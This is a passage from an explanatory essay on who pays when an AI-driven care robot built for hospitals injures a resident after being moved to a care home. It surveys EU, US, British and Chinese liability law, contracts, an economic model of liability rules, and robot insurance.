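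The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI systems, gives more weight to a system's intended purpose. It distinguishes a provider, who develops a system and markets it under its own name, from a deployer, who uses the system at work. The provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents define the intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use. Suppose a clinic buys a robot made to greet visitors, then uses it to decide which emergency patients to treat first. Emergency triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so by changing the robot's purpose the clinic would become its provider and take on duties such as managing risks and preparing technical documentation.

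The care home would probably remain a deployer if the night robot is already a high-risk system, for example because it is a medical device that needs outside certification. The rule about new purposes covers only systems that were not high-risk before. The home would still have to follow the instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the robot, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. Running a hospital robot in a care home against the instructions would break the first of these duties.

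These duties don't help the woman yet, because a 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as triage, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Authorities enforce the Act mainly with fines, and it gives an injured person no general right to damages. But under the Directive, a court must presume that the product was defective if the company broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered.

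The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, will help her lawyers in a similar way. It requires makers to assess the hazards that may arise as a self-learning machine changes in the ways its maker intends. A risk assessment that covered only the night robot's first day would not meet that requirement.

### Proving it

The woman has to prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused the harm. She has never seen the robot's code and may not remember the fall. The Directive eases this burden of proof in two steps.

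If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. It can also require the company to present the evidence in a form she can understand, which may mean compiling a new document. The robot's log might show 601 calls and nothing after them. If the company fails to disclose the required evidence, the court must presume the robot was defective.

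The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if she shows that what she claims is likely but faces "excessive difficulties" in proving it, for instance because the technology is complex. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes her case hard to prove. The company may then try to rebut the presumption. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that would make the presumption easier to obtain, and that courts may have to decide whether the Directive allows this.

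Under these rules, an injured person can request a robot's log of its decisions and reasons as evidence, which makes a recorder more valuable than its designers may have expected. A company might prefer not to keep such a log, but if European or national law requires one and the robot can't produce it, the court presumes the robot is defective.

### Harms that the Directive leaves out

The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for work. National law determines whether the woman can recover money for her pain.

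This list omits many of the harms that a badly fitting moral component might cause. If the night robot insulted a resident, he would have no claim under the Directive unless the insult caused a medically recognised illness. Privacy violations and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves either. The patient whose care robot told a flatmate about his diabetes would have to use data protection law. The hotel guest whom a robot followed because he didn't speak would have to show that a law against discrimination applied to the hotel.

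Product liability is therefore strongest where a robot's moral component most resembles an ordinary safety device. Under the Directive, a maker may owe less if its robot humiliates a thousand people than if it breaks one person's wrist.

### The claim against the home

The Directive uses the term "economic operator" for makers, importers and others in the supply chain, so a care home that only uses a robot is not one. The woman's claim against the home depends on national law, usually on her contract with the home or negligence. She would argue that a careful home would have read the label, asked how residents' long stays affect the robot, and kept someone on the corridor until it had an answer.

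In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it completed the withdrawal that October. European law therefore helps the woman prove her claim against the company but gives her no equivalent help against the home.

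The home's carelessness doesn't reduce the company's liability to her. If a defect and the act of a third party together cause an injury, the maker owes the victim full compensation. A court may reduce the amount only if the victim, or someone for whom she is responsible, was at fault. It would be hard to argue that a feverish woman who got up confused in the night was at fault.

### The United States: dividing the fault

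American product liability is mostly state law. In most states the woman could argue that the robot had a defective design or that the company failed to warn about its limits. Many courts decide design cases by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A good candidate is a robot that could not stop calling altogether, though it would raise some pointless alarms. To show a failure to warn, she would argue that nobody told the staff that their answers about one man affected everyone else.

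The company would argue that the home misused the robot. That defence works best when nobody could have foreseen the use, and this one was easy to foresee. Altering a product doesn't automatically free its maker from liability either. Rabb (2026), in *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On*, reports that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded.

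Even if the woman wins, the jury may divide the fault. The best-known recent example is Benavides v. Tesla, a case about ordinary driver assistance with no moral component. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system on. According to Electrek, he dropped his phone and bent down to get it, and the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, Autopilot had detected both the stop sign and the parked car.

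In August 2025 the jury assigned 33 per cent of the fault to Tesla. The technology site 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡*, reports that Tesla was to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. If $43 million is a third of the loss, the total loss was about $130 million, and the rest was the driver's share.

Under the European rule, a defective car's maker would owe the victims the whole $130 million and could then try to recover some of it from the driver. European courts award far smaller sums, so Tesla would hardly have paid more there overall. But the rule matters a great deal to victims when a careless operator has no money, because in Florida they may never collect the operator's share. Some other states, like the Directive, let victims collect everything from a single defendant.

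At the trial, the victims' lawyers argued partly that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways with controlled access but let drivers switch it on elsewhere. The crash happened on a two-lane road. Lawyers could make the same argument against a company that labels a robot "for hospitals" but lets it run anywhere. If the company could have made the robot check where it was, or at least ask how long people stay, a jury may wonder why it relied on a leaflet to limit the robot's use.

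The verdict may still be overturned. The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld it in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia urged the court to overturn the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That would be about $129 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation. The Washington Legal Foundation, a business-friendly legal group, stresses in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the jury held the driver primarily responsible.

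The appeal was pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page on the case, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, objects to requiring carmakers to adopt features that are not industry standard. If the court agrees and other courts follow, the woman's claim about the robot's design would be harder to win, since it may not be standard for a robot to check whether it is in the right kind of building.

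### Britain: one law for cars, an older one for care robots

In Britain, a passenger or pedestrian hurt by a self-driving car has a clearer right to compensation than a care home resident hurt by a robot. Under a 2018 law, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then reclaim the money from whoever is liable. An owner who altered the software without permission may have to repay the insurer, but the insurer still pays an injured pedestrian.

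Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company that obtains authorisation for a self-driving car becomes responsible for how the car drives itself. The person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for how the car drives while the system is on, but they keep other duties, such as insuring it. If there is no such person, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Authorisation also specifies where and in what circumstances the car may drive itself, which gives the operational design domain legal force. The government plans to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

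Nothing comparable exists for a robot in a corridor. The woman would have to use the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented Europe's 1985 rules and remains in force after Brexit. Like those rules, the Act makes the company strictly liable for a defective robot but lets the company argue that the defect arose after the sale. A robot with built-in software is clearly a product, but it is much less clear whether a model that the robot uses online is one.

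The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, began reviewing product liability in 2025, including how the Act deals with software and AI. The review has not changed the law so far. Northern Ireland is changing its law sooner because it has to implement the new Directive by 9 December 2026, according to *Transposition Time Updates*, a series by the law firm CMS. A Belfast resident could therefore have better rights than a Liverpool resident after the same kind of fall.

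In both places the woman could also sue the home for negligence. If the court found the company and the home liable for the same injury, she could collect the full damages from either, and the court could then divide the cost between them.

### China: who was running the robot?

In China, too, the maker of a defective product is liable without fault. The injured person may claim from the maker or the seller, and whichever pays can recover the money from the other if the other caused the defect. An operator is normally liable only if at fault. Employers are liable for harm their staff cause at work, and people who manage public places or organise mass events have a duty to keep visitors safe.

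Rental complicates this because a robot may come with or without an operator. Zhang Li, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told 法治日报 that a rental firm that sends an operator is providing a service as well as a machine. If that operator makes a mistake, the firm is usually the main party liable, and it can reclaim the money from the employee only if they acted intentionally or with gross negligence. If the floor was slippery or there was no barrier, the organiser is usually the main party liable. The maker is liable for defects in design or manufacture and for failing to explain the limits on use.

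The night robot would probably fall into the last group. If the care home had rented it without an operator, the home would be running it, and the rental firm would be in a better position than if its own employee had sat beside the robot. The company could still be liable, because Zhang expects a maker to explain limits such as "hospital wards only". A Beijing lawyer, Xu Ying, told the newspaper that an accident may have several causes, such as an unstable robot, a missing site test and a poor barrier. Courts then divide liability according to each party's fault and contribution, and may divide it equally if they can't determine these.

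The rental firm in Linyi paid all the medical and nutrition costs of the boy hurt at its show. Liu Xiaocheng said that rental companies mostly pay to avoid disputes and keep their clients, so the payment is weak evidence of what a court would have ordered. If he was right that the robot couldn't stop mid-routine, the family might have had a claim against its maker, though the newspaper mentions none.

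### How contracts move the loss

Liu's contracts usually cover payment and the length of the show, but rarely cover who pays for an accident. A similar gap led to a dispute in Hangzhou in December 2025, after a rented humanoid lost its balance on a red carpet at a restaurant opening and smashed a drinks machine. The organiser blamed careless operation, and the rental firm replied that it had asked for a level floor in advance. The contract didn't specify who would pay, so they settled privately and each bore its own loss.

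In the case of the night robot, the company could have settled the matter with the home by having it sign an indemnity, a promise to repay whatever the company has to pay because of use outside hospitals. If the woman's loss is €300,000, she collects it all from the company, which then claims the same amount from the home. Without the indemnity, a court might divide the loss between them, perhaps €200,000 to the company and €100,000 to the home. If the home has gone bankrupt, the company bears the whole loss in either case, but the woman is still paid in full.

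The home could also use a contract. It could insist on a written promise that the robot suits residents who stay for years, and claim for breach of contract if that turns out to be false. A care home with one building may struggle to get such a promise from a large manufacturer. A small software firm may also have little bargaining power, and the Directive lets it agree with a robot maker that the maker won't try to recover from it any compensation the maker has to pay. The woman could still sue the software firm despite that agreement.

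The businesses cannot sign away her rights. The Directive bars contract terms that limit or exclude liability towards the injured person. Britain's 1987 Act has a similar ban, and Chinese law voids contract terms that exclude liability for injuring the other party. In the United States, the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many state courts, says a seller's disclaimer does not defeat a valid product claim for injury caused by a new product. The woman also never signed the contract between the company and the home, and a contract generally binds only those who agree to it.

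### "Not for safety-critical use"

Model suppliers use their terms to distance themselves from responsibility for accidents. Google DeepMind offers its Gemini Robotics ER 2 model to developers for use in robots, but the model card forbids using it for safety-critical work. The card's examples are healthcare, transportation, and any other area where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Read broadly, that covers many robots, including one that clears tables, because it could drop a plate and injure someone.

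If the night robot's maker built it around this model anyway, Google could have a contract claim against the maker for breaking the terms, or could cut off its access to the model. The woman's lawyers could use the same sentence to show that the maker had been told of the risk. If the maker had passed the warning on to the care home, they could use it against the home in the same way.

The restriction would protect Google less against a claim by the woman. Google couldn't hold her to terms she never accepted, and in Europe it couldn't rely on them to limit its liability to her. But it could use them to argue that its model wasn't defective, since nobody was entitled to expect it to be safe for watching patients. It might also invoke the Directive's exemption for a component maker when the defect lies in the design of the finished product. A court could well accept this if the model worked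 as described and the robot's maker had chosen the wrong part.

A supplier's argument that it could not have foreseen a forbidden use gets weaker as such uses become more common. If dozens of companies openly sold care robots built on its model, and the supplier kept taking their money, it would struggle to make that argument. A supplier that wants to keep its model out of hospitals would do better to check what its customers are building than just to forbid the use.

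Such a statement may have a more definite effect under the AI Act. When a customer turns an AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider normally has to cooperate with the new provider and supply information. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The maker of the night robot could then be fully responsible for a model whose workings it has no right to see.

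## How should the cost of failure be divided between designers and operators?

Today's liability rules may not be best for a robot that moves to a new setting. A good rule should compensate victims and give designers and operators a reason to prevent accidents. It should also be fair and not make useful robots so expensive that nobody sells them.

These aims can conflict. If the night robot's maker had to pay for every fall in every building, the woman on the stairs would get her money, but a small robot company might stop selling to care homes. The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), a resolution, calls for legislation that would protect victims and deter harm while leaving small businesses enough freedom to develop products.

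Fairness doesn't settle the matter either. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, independent advisers to the European Commission, gives several reasons for making someone bear a loss: they behaved badly, benefited from the activity, controlled the risk, or could have avoided or insured it most cheaply. The care home benefited from the night robot and chose the building, but the company controlled the software.

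### What economists ask of a liability rule

Economists usually leave fairness aside and look for the rule that makes accidents and precautions cost least in total. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, begins with a single party who can prevent an accident. If it spends x on care, an accident that does harm h has probability p(x), and the total expected cost is:

x + p(x)h

This total is smallest at some level of spending, x\*. A strictly liable party bears the whole total, so it has a reason to spend x\*. Under a negligence rule that requires x\*, a party that spends x\* doesn't pay for accidents. If it spends less, it pays for accidents too, and its expected cost is at least x\* + p(x\*)h. It therefore spends x\* under either rule.

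The choice of liability rule matters more when the designer and the operator could each prevent the accident, as they often can when a robot moves to a new setting.

### An invented example

Suppose a care home rents a hospital robot for a year. The figures here are invented. If nobody takes precautions, there is a 2 per cent chance that the robot will do $500,000 of harm because it doesn't suit the new site. The designer can spend $2,000 on a context check, which looks for rules that make sense only in a hospital. The home can spend $3,000 on a local trial. The check cuts the risk to 1 per cent and the trial cuts it to 1.2 per cent. Together they cut it to 0.2 per cent, because each finds faults that the other misses.

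| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Designer's check | $2,000 | $5,000 | $7,000 |
| Operator's trial | $3,000 | $6,000 | $9,000 |
| Both | $5,000 | $1,000 | $6,000 |

The best result is for the designer to do the check and the home to run the trial. If the designer must pay for every accident, the check reduces its expected costs from $10,000 to $7,000, so it does the check. But a trial would cost the home $3,000 and save money only for the designer, so the home doesn't run one, and the total expected cost stays at $7,000. If the home must pay for every accident, it runs the trial, but the designer skips the check, and the total is $9,000.

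Splitting every loss by a fixed percentage doesn't work either, because the shares needed to make both the designer's check and the home's trial worthwhile add up to more than the whole loss. If the home runs its trial, the designer's $2,000 check prevents a further $5,000 of expected harm, so the designer must bear at least 40 per cent of the loss for the check to be worthwhile. If the designer does its check, the home's $3,000 trial prevents a further $4,000, so the home must bear at least 75 per cent.

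*Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) proposes a rule called manufacturer residual liability, which avoids this problem. Under this rule, an operator pays for accidents caused by its own negligence, and the manufacturer pays for accidents that happen even though the operator and the victim took reasonable care. Parisi explains in *Liability or no liability?* that the manufacturer is liable for these accidents even if the robot had no defect and did not malfunction.

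Suppose courts count the trial as reasonable care. A home that skips the trial would pay at least $5,000 on average, so it spends $3,000 to run one. The designer can then expect to pay for any accident that still happens. Its average cost would be $6,000 without the check and $3,000 with it, including the price of the check, so it does the check. The combined average cost to the home and the designer falls to $6,000.

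The reverse rule would work just as well in this example. If the designer paid whenever it had skipped its check, and the home paid otherwise, both would still take precautions. Guerra and colleagues prefer to leave the remaining losses with the manufacturer because courts can't easily tell how much safety research it should have done. In their model, it chooses its research spending r to make this sum as small as possible:

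r + (wz/r)pL

Here w is how much the operator uses the robot, z is how much the victim does the activity that exposes her to it, p reflects how careful they both are, and L is the loss. The sum is smallest when wzpL/r² = 1, which means the last dollar of research prevents a dollar of expected harm. A manufacturer that pays for the remaining accidents has a reason to spend that much, and no court has to work out the figure.

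Under residual liability, a home that has run its trial pays nothing for the accidents that remain, so it may use the robot even where the benefit is small. Guerra and colleagues answer that the manufacturer can record how much each customer uses the robot and charge accordingly, so the home would pay for the extra risk through its rental bill.

### When the assumptions fail

The example assumes that courts can recognise reasonable care, which is hard without a standard for retesting robots at new sites. If courts demanded a $12,000 trial, the home would do better to run the ordinary $3,000 trial and pay for any accidents, at an expected cost of $9,000. The designer would then owe nothing and would skip its check, as under strict liability for the operator. If courts instead accepted a form signed by the manager as reasonable care, the home would sign one and skip the trial. Shavell adds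 that when courts make unpredictable mistakes, people tend to take more care than is worthwhile, to be safe.

If the designer and the home each had to pay the full loss, one to the victim and the other to the state, both would have a reason to take care, and courts wouldn't need to judge how careful either had been. Guerra and colleagues discuss a proposal by Shavell for automated vehicles in which damages go to the state, and object that victims would have no reason to sue. Having one party pay the victim would answer that objection, but many people would think it unfair to charge the two parties a total of $1 million for $500,000 of harm, and both would have more reason to hide an accident.

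The example also assumes that the parties can't bargain. If they can, it matters less who is liable. A designer that had to pay for every accident would save $4,000 from a trial that costs the home $3,000, so it could take $3,500 off the rent of any home that ran one. This works only if the designer can tell a real trial from a token one.

Some firms can't pay for the harm they cause. If the designer has only $100,000, that is the most it can lose. With the trial done, the check reduces the designer's expected payment from $1,200 to $200, so the designer won't spend $2,000 on the check. If an accident happens, the victim gets a fifth of what she is owed.

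The residual rule also leaves a victim unpaid if a negligent operator is bankrupt, because the manufacturer owes nothing when the operator was at fault. The manufacturer could instead pay her first and then claim the money from the operator. A solvent operator would still have the same reason to be careful, and the manufacturer would have a reason to avoid customers who couldn't pay.

Finally, the example assumes that everyone knows the risks. If the designer believed that its check would cut the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, it would expect the check to save $500, and would skip it even if it had to pay for every accident. The designer would be slow to learn of such a mistake from experience, because a risk of 0.2 per cent a year means one accident in 500 robot-years on average.

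Legal costs weaken the case for residual liability less than one might expect, because a rule that prevents accidents also prevents lawsuits. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system costs at least a dollar to run for every dollar that victims receive, and arguments about negligence make a case more expensive. If legal costs equalled the harm, they would raise the total from $6,000 to $7,000 when both parties act, and from $7,000 to $12,000 when only the designer does.

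A more serious objection is that liability may not change what companies do. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, finds no evidence that Europe's product liability rules have made companies invest more in safety, and gives more credit to safety regulation and reputation. But it notes that few victims have sued under those rules and fewer have won, so a rule that paid victims more often might have more effect. Guerra and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tried their rule.

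### Should the operator pay first?

The Expert Group proposed strict liability for operators of robots that work in public spaces and can typically cause significant harm. It defined the operator as whoever controls the risk of using the robot and also benefits from its use. A robot may have both a "frontend" operator, who decides where and when to use it, and a "backend" operator, who continues to define its features and support it. Whichever has more control would be liable. A company that constantly updates a robot could therefore be liable as its operator, even if a care home owns it.

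In October 2020 the European Parliament backed a similar plan by 626 votes to 25. Operators of high-risk AI systems on an official list would be strictly liable for harm. If a system had more than one operator, the victim could claim the full amount from any of them, and the operators would then divide the cost according to how much control each had. Bertolini also favours strict liability for high-risk systems, but with a single operator who pays the victim and can then claim from others in the supply chain, so the victim would not have to work out who caused the fault before suing.

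One objection to holding operators liable is that a care home can't repair a robot's software. The Expert Group noted that as machines take over more decisions, technical faults will cause a larger share of accidents, and the producer can often prevent those most cheaply. But it also noted that the user still decides when, where and why to use the machine, and that if the producer were liable, the user would still pay for the producer's insurance through the machine's price.

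That reply is strong when the accident happens because somebody moved the robot, but it doesn't give the designer a reason to check the robot's rules. Letting the operator recover money from the designer would help if the amount depended on whether the designer had been careful. If the amount depended only on each party's degree of control, it could work like the fixed percentages in the invented example, which left at least one party with no reason to act.

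The Expert Group would not apply strict operator liability to every robot. It thought the rule might be inappropriate for surgical or industrial robots used in confined places, where contracts or workers' compensation already protect the people at risk. Moving a robot from a factory to a pavement could therefore change both the danger and the liability rule that applies.

The night robot would probably fall outside strict operator liability, because it works indoors among people who have contracts with the home. Another of the Expert Group's proposals, which would extend employers' liability for their staff to machines that replace them, fits it better. If a night nurse had noticed the woman on the stairs and ignored her, the home would have to pay. It is hard to see why buying a robot to do the nurse's job should leave the woman worse off.

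This would require a standard for judging the robot. The Expert Group suggests comparing it with a human at first, and with similar machines on the market once those machines outperform humans. The home would then pay only for falls that a competent nurse, or later a good robot, would have dealt with.

### Should the designer pay for everything?

A designer could also be strictly liable for all harm that its robot's decisions cause, even without a defect. The Expert Group would still require a defect, but producers couldn't argue that the defect was impossible to foresee if they could have predicted that unforeseen developments might occur. Producers could predict this for most robots that learn or work in varied places.

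Full designer liability would spare the victim an argument about what counts as a defect. But in the invented example it gave the home no reason to run a trial, and it could make robots expensive. Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026) reports an underwriter's warning that lower injury rates may not reduce what robotaxi companies pay in American courts. If makers of care robots fear "nuclear verdicts", which are exceptionally large jury awards, they may avoid frail customers, some of whom would benefit most.

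Supporters can reply that a designer can charge more for risky uses or insist on a trial. It could also rent out its robots instead of selling them, which Guerra and colleagues suggest would help manufacturers replace old machines. These measures work while the designer knows where the robot is. If a hospital sells its night robot to a care home, the designer may have no contract with the new owner and no way to charge for the extra risk the move created.

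### Should liability follow the stated setting?

Another option is to make the designer pay for accidents in the setting it says the robot is for, and the operator pay for accidents elsewhere. Guerra and colleagues' rule already does part of this, because they treat use outside a robot's "designed range of applications" as negligence by the operator. But they also hold the manufacturer responsible when a robot causes an accident by behaving badly in a new, unforeseen circumstance. A failure after a move to a new setting can easily fit both descriptions. The night robot, for example, was outside a hospital and failed because of a weakness nobody had foreseen.

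A designer could exploit this rule by stating an absurdly narrow setting. If a robot is labelled "for wards with fewer than ten patients, all under 60", almost every accident becomes the operator's fault. Customers might refuse to buy such a robot, but they may not read the label. The Expert Group offers a better safeguard by pairing the two sides' duties. The operator must choose the right system for the task, and the producer must design, describe and market it so that the operator can make that choice. A court could then disregard a stated setting that was much narrower than the one the company advertised.

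Even an honest description is a poor basis for deciding whether to compensate the victim, because she had no say in where the robot worked. It is better used to divide the cost between the designer and the operator after one of them has compensated her.

### Could the robot itself be liable?

In 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving robots a form of "electronic personality". Companies are already legal persons that can own property and be sued. If a robot had a similar status, a victim who didn't know whether to blame the designer, the model supplier or the home could sue the robot.

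A robot has no money unless somebody gives it some, which makes it difficult to hold the robot itself liable. The Expert Group uses the example of a self-driving car that is liable for its own accidents. If the car has too little money, its victims will seek compensation from whoever benefits from it. If it has enough money or insurance to pay them as well as existing rules would, making it a legal person is only a formality.

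Making the robot a legal person could also weaken the reasons to be careful. In the invented example, if only the robot could be liable and its fund came from a flat fee, neither the designer nor the home would save money by taking precautions, and the total would return to $10,000. Fees that fall when the designer checks the rules or the home runs a trial might solve this, but they are a form of insurance and don't require the robot to be a person. By 2020, the European Parliament had concluded that legal personality for AI systems was unnecessary.

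### Insurance in theory and in 2026

Compulsory insurance is the most direct way to deal with firms that can't pay. The European Parliament wanted it for high-risk AI systems. The Expert Group thinks it is more suitable when harm is more frequent or severe and operators are less able to pay for it themselves. It also suggests compensation funds for victims with valid claims that nobody can pay. A fund financed by a flat charge would make careful firms subsidise careless ones, which is a good reason to use it only as a last resort.

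Shavell argues that whether liability insurance makes people less careful depends on what the insurer can observe. The standard objection to insurance is that people take less care when somebody else pays, and Shavell notes that the Soviet Union banned liability insurance altogether. Suppose the law makes the designer with only $100,000 insure the full $500,000. If the insurer can verify the context check, doing it lowers a fair premium from $6,000 to $1,000, so the designer again has a reason to do the check. If the insurer can't verify it, the premium is the same either way, and Shavell expects customers to buy only partial cover. Keeping some of the risk gives them some reason to be careful, but partial cover may again leave a victim of a poor firm without full payment.

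Insurers have begun to sell cover for robots. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) notes that standard car, property and liability policies don't usually cover the risks of humanoids, self-driving cars and factory automation. Pricing by the day or the mile resembles the usage charge Guerra and colleagues have in mind, since a customer who uses the machine more pays more.

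The insurer Tokio Marine HCC and the broker Adrian Flux are launching what they call Britain's first household policy for humanoid robots (O'Hanlon, *Tokio Marine launches humanoid robot coverage*, 2026). It covers theft, damage, malfunctions and liability (Beinsure, *Tokio Marine HCC launches first humanoid robot home insurance*, 2026). A household policy doesn't help a care home, but it could matter to a family that brings home a robot built for a different setting.

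China's insurance market for robots is a little older. The Russian news agency Prime (2026) reports in *Робот ошибся — кто заплатит* that the insurer CPIC launched a policy for commercial humanoids in September 2025. It covers both the robot and damage to third parties. Another insurer, Ping An, has included the premium in lease payments, so customers who lease a robot are insured automatically.

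Few robots have such cover so far, even in China. On 17 April 2026, the insurer PICC paid 5,976.87 yuan (less than $1,000) after a rented robot tipped over. 法治日报 describes this as the first insurance claim paid in the country for a robot of this kind. Most rental operators the newspaper interviewed didn't know how to get insurance. It is also hard to tell from such a small claim how insurers would handle a serious injury.

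Insurers may also disagree about which of them should pay. In *When A Hacked Robot Breaks Something, Which Policy Pays?* (Hinton, 2026), Yoav Levy, head of the monitoring company Upstream, points out that a hacked robot, a robot with faulty software and a badly configured robot can all do the same damage. Depending on the cause, a different party may be responsible and a different policy may apply. The problem is real, though Levy has a commercial interest in it because Upstream sells monitoring that would help to identify the cause.

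The night robot would be hard to fit into these categories, since nobody hacked it and nothing broke. An insurer could call the failure a software fault, because the rules were badly designed, or a configuration error, because the home used hospital settings. If the company and the home had different insurers, each would have a reason to choose the description that made the other pay. The insurers could avoid a long dispute by agreeing before the move that one of them will pay the victim first.
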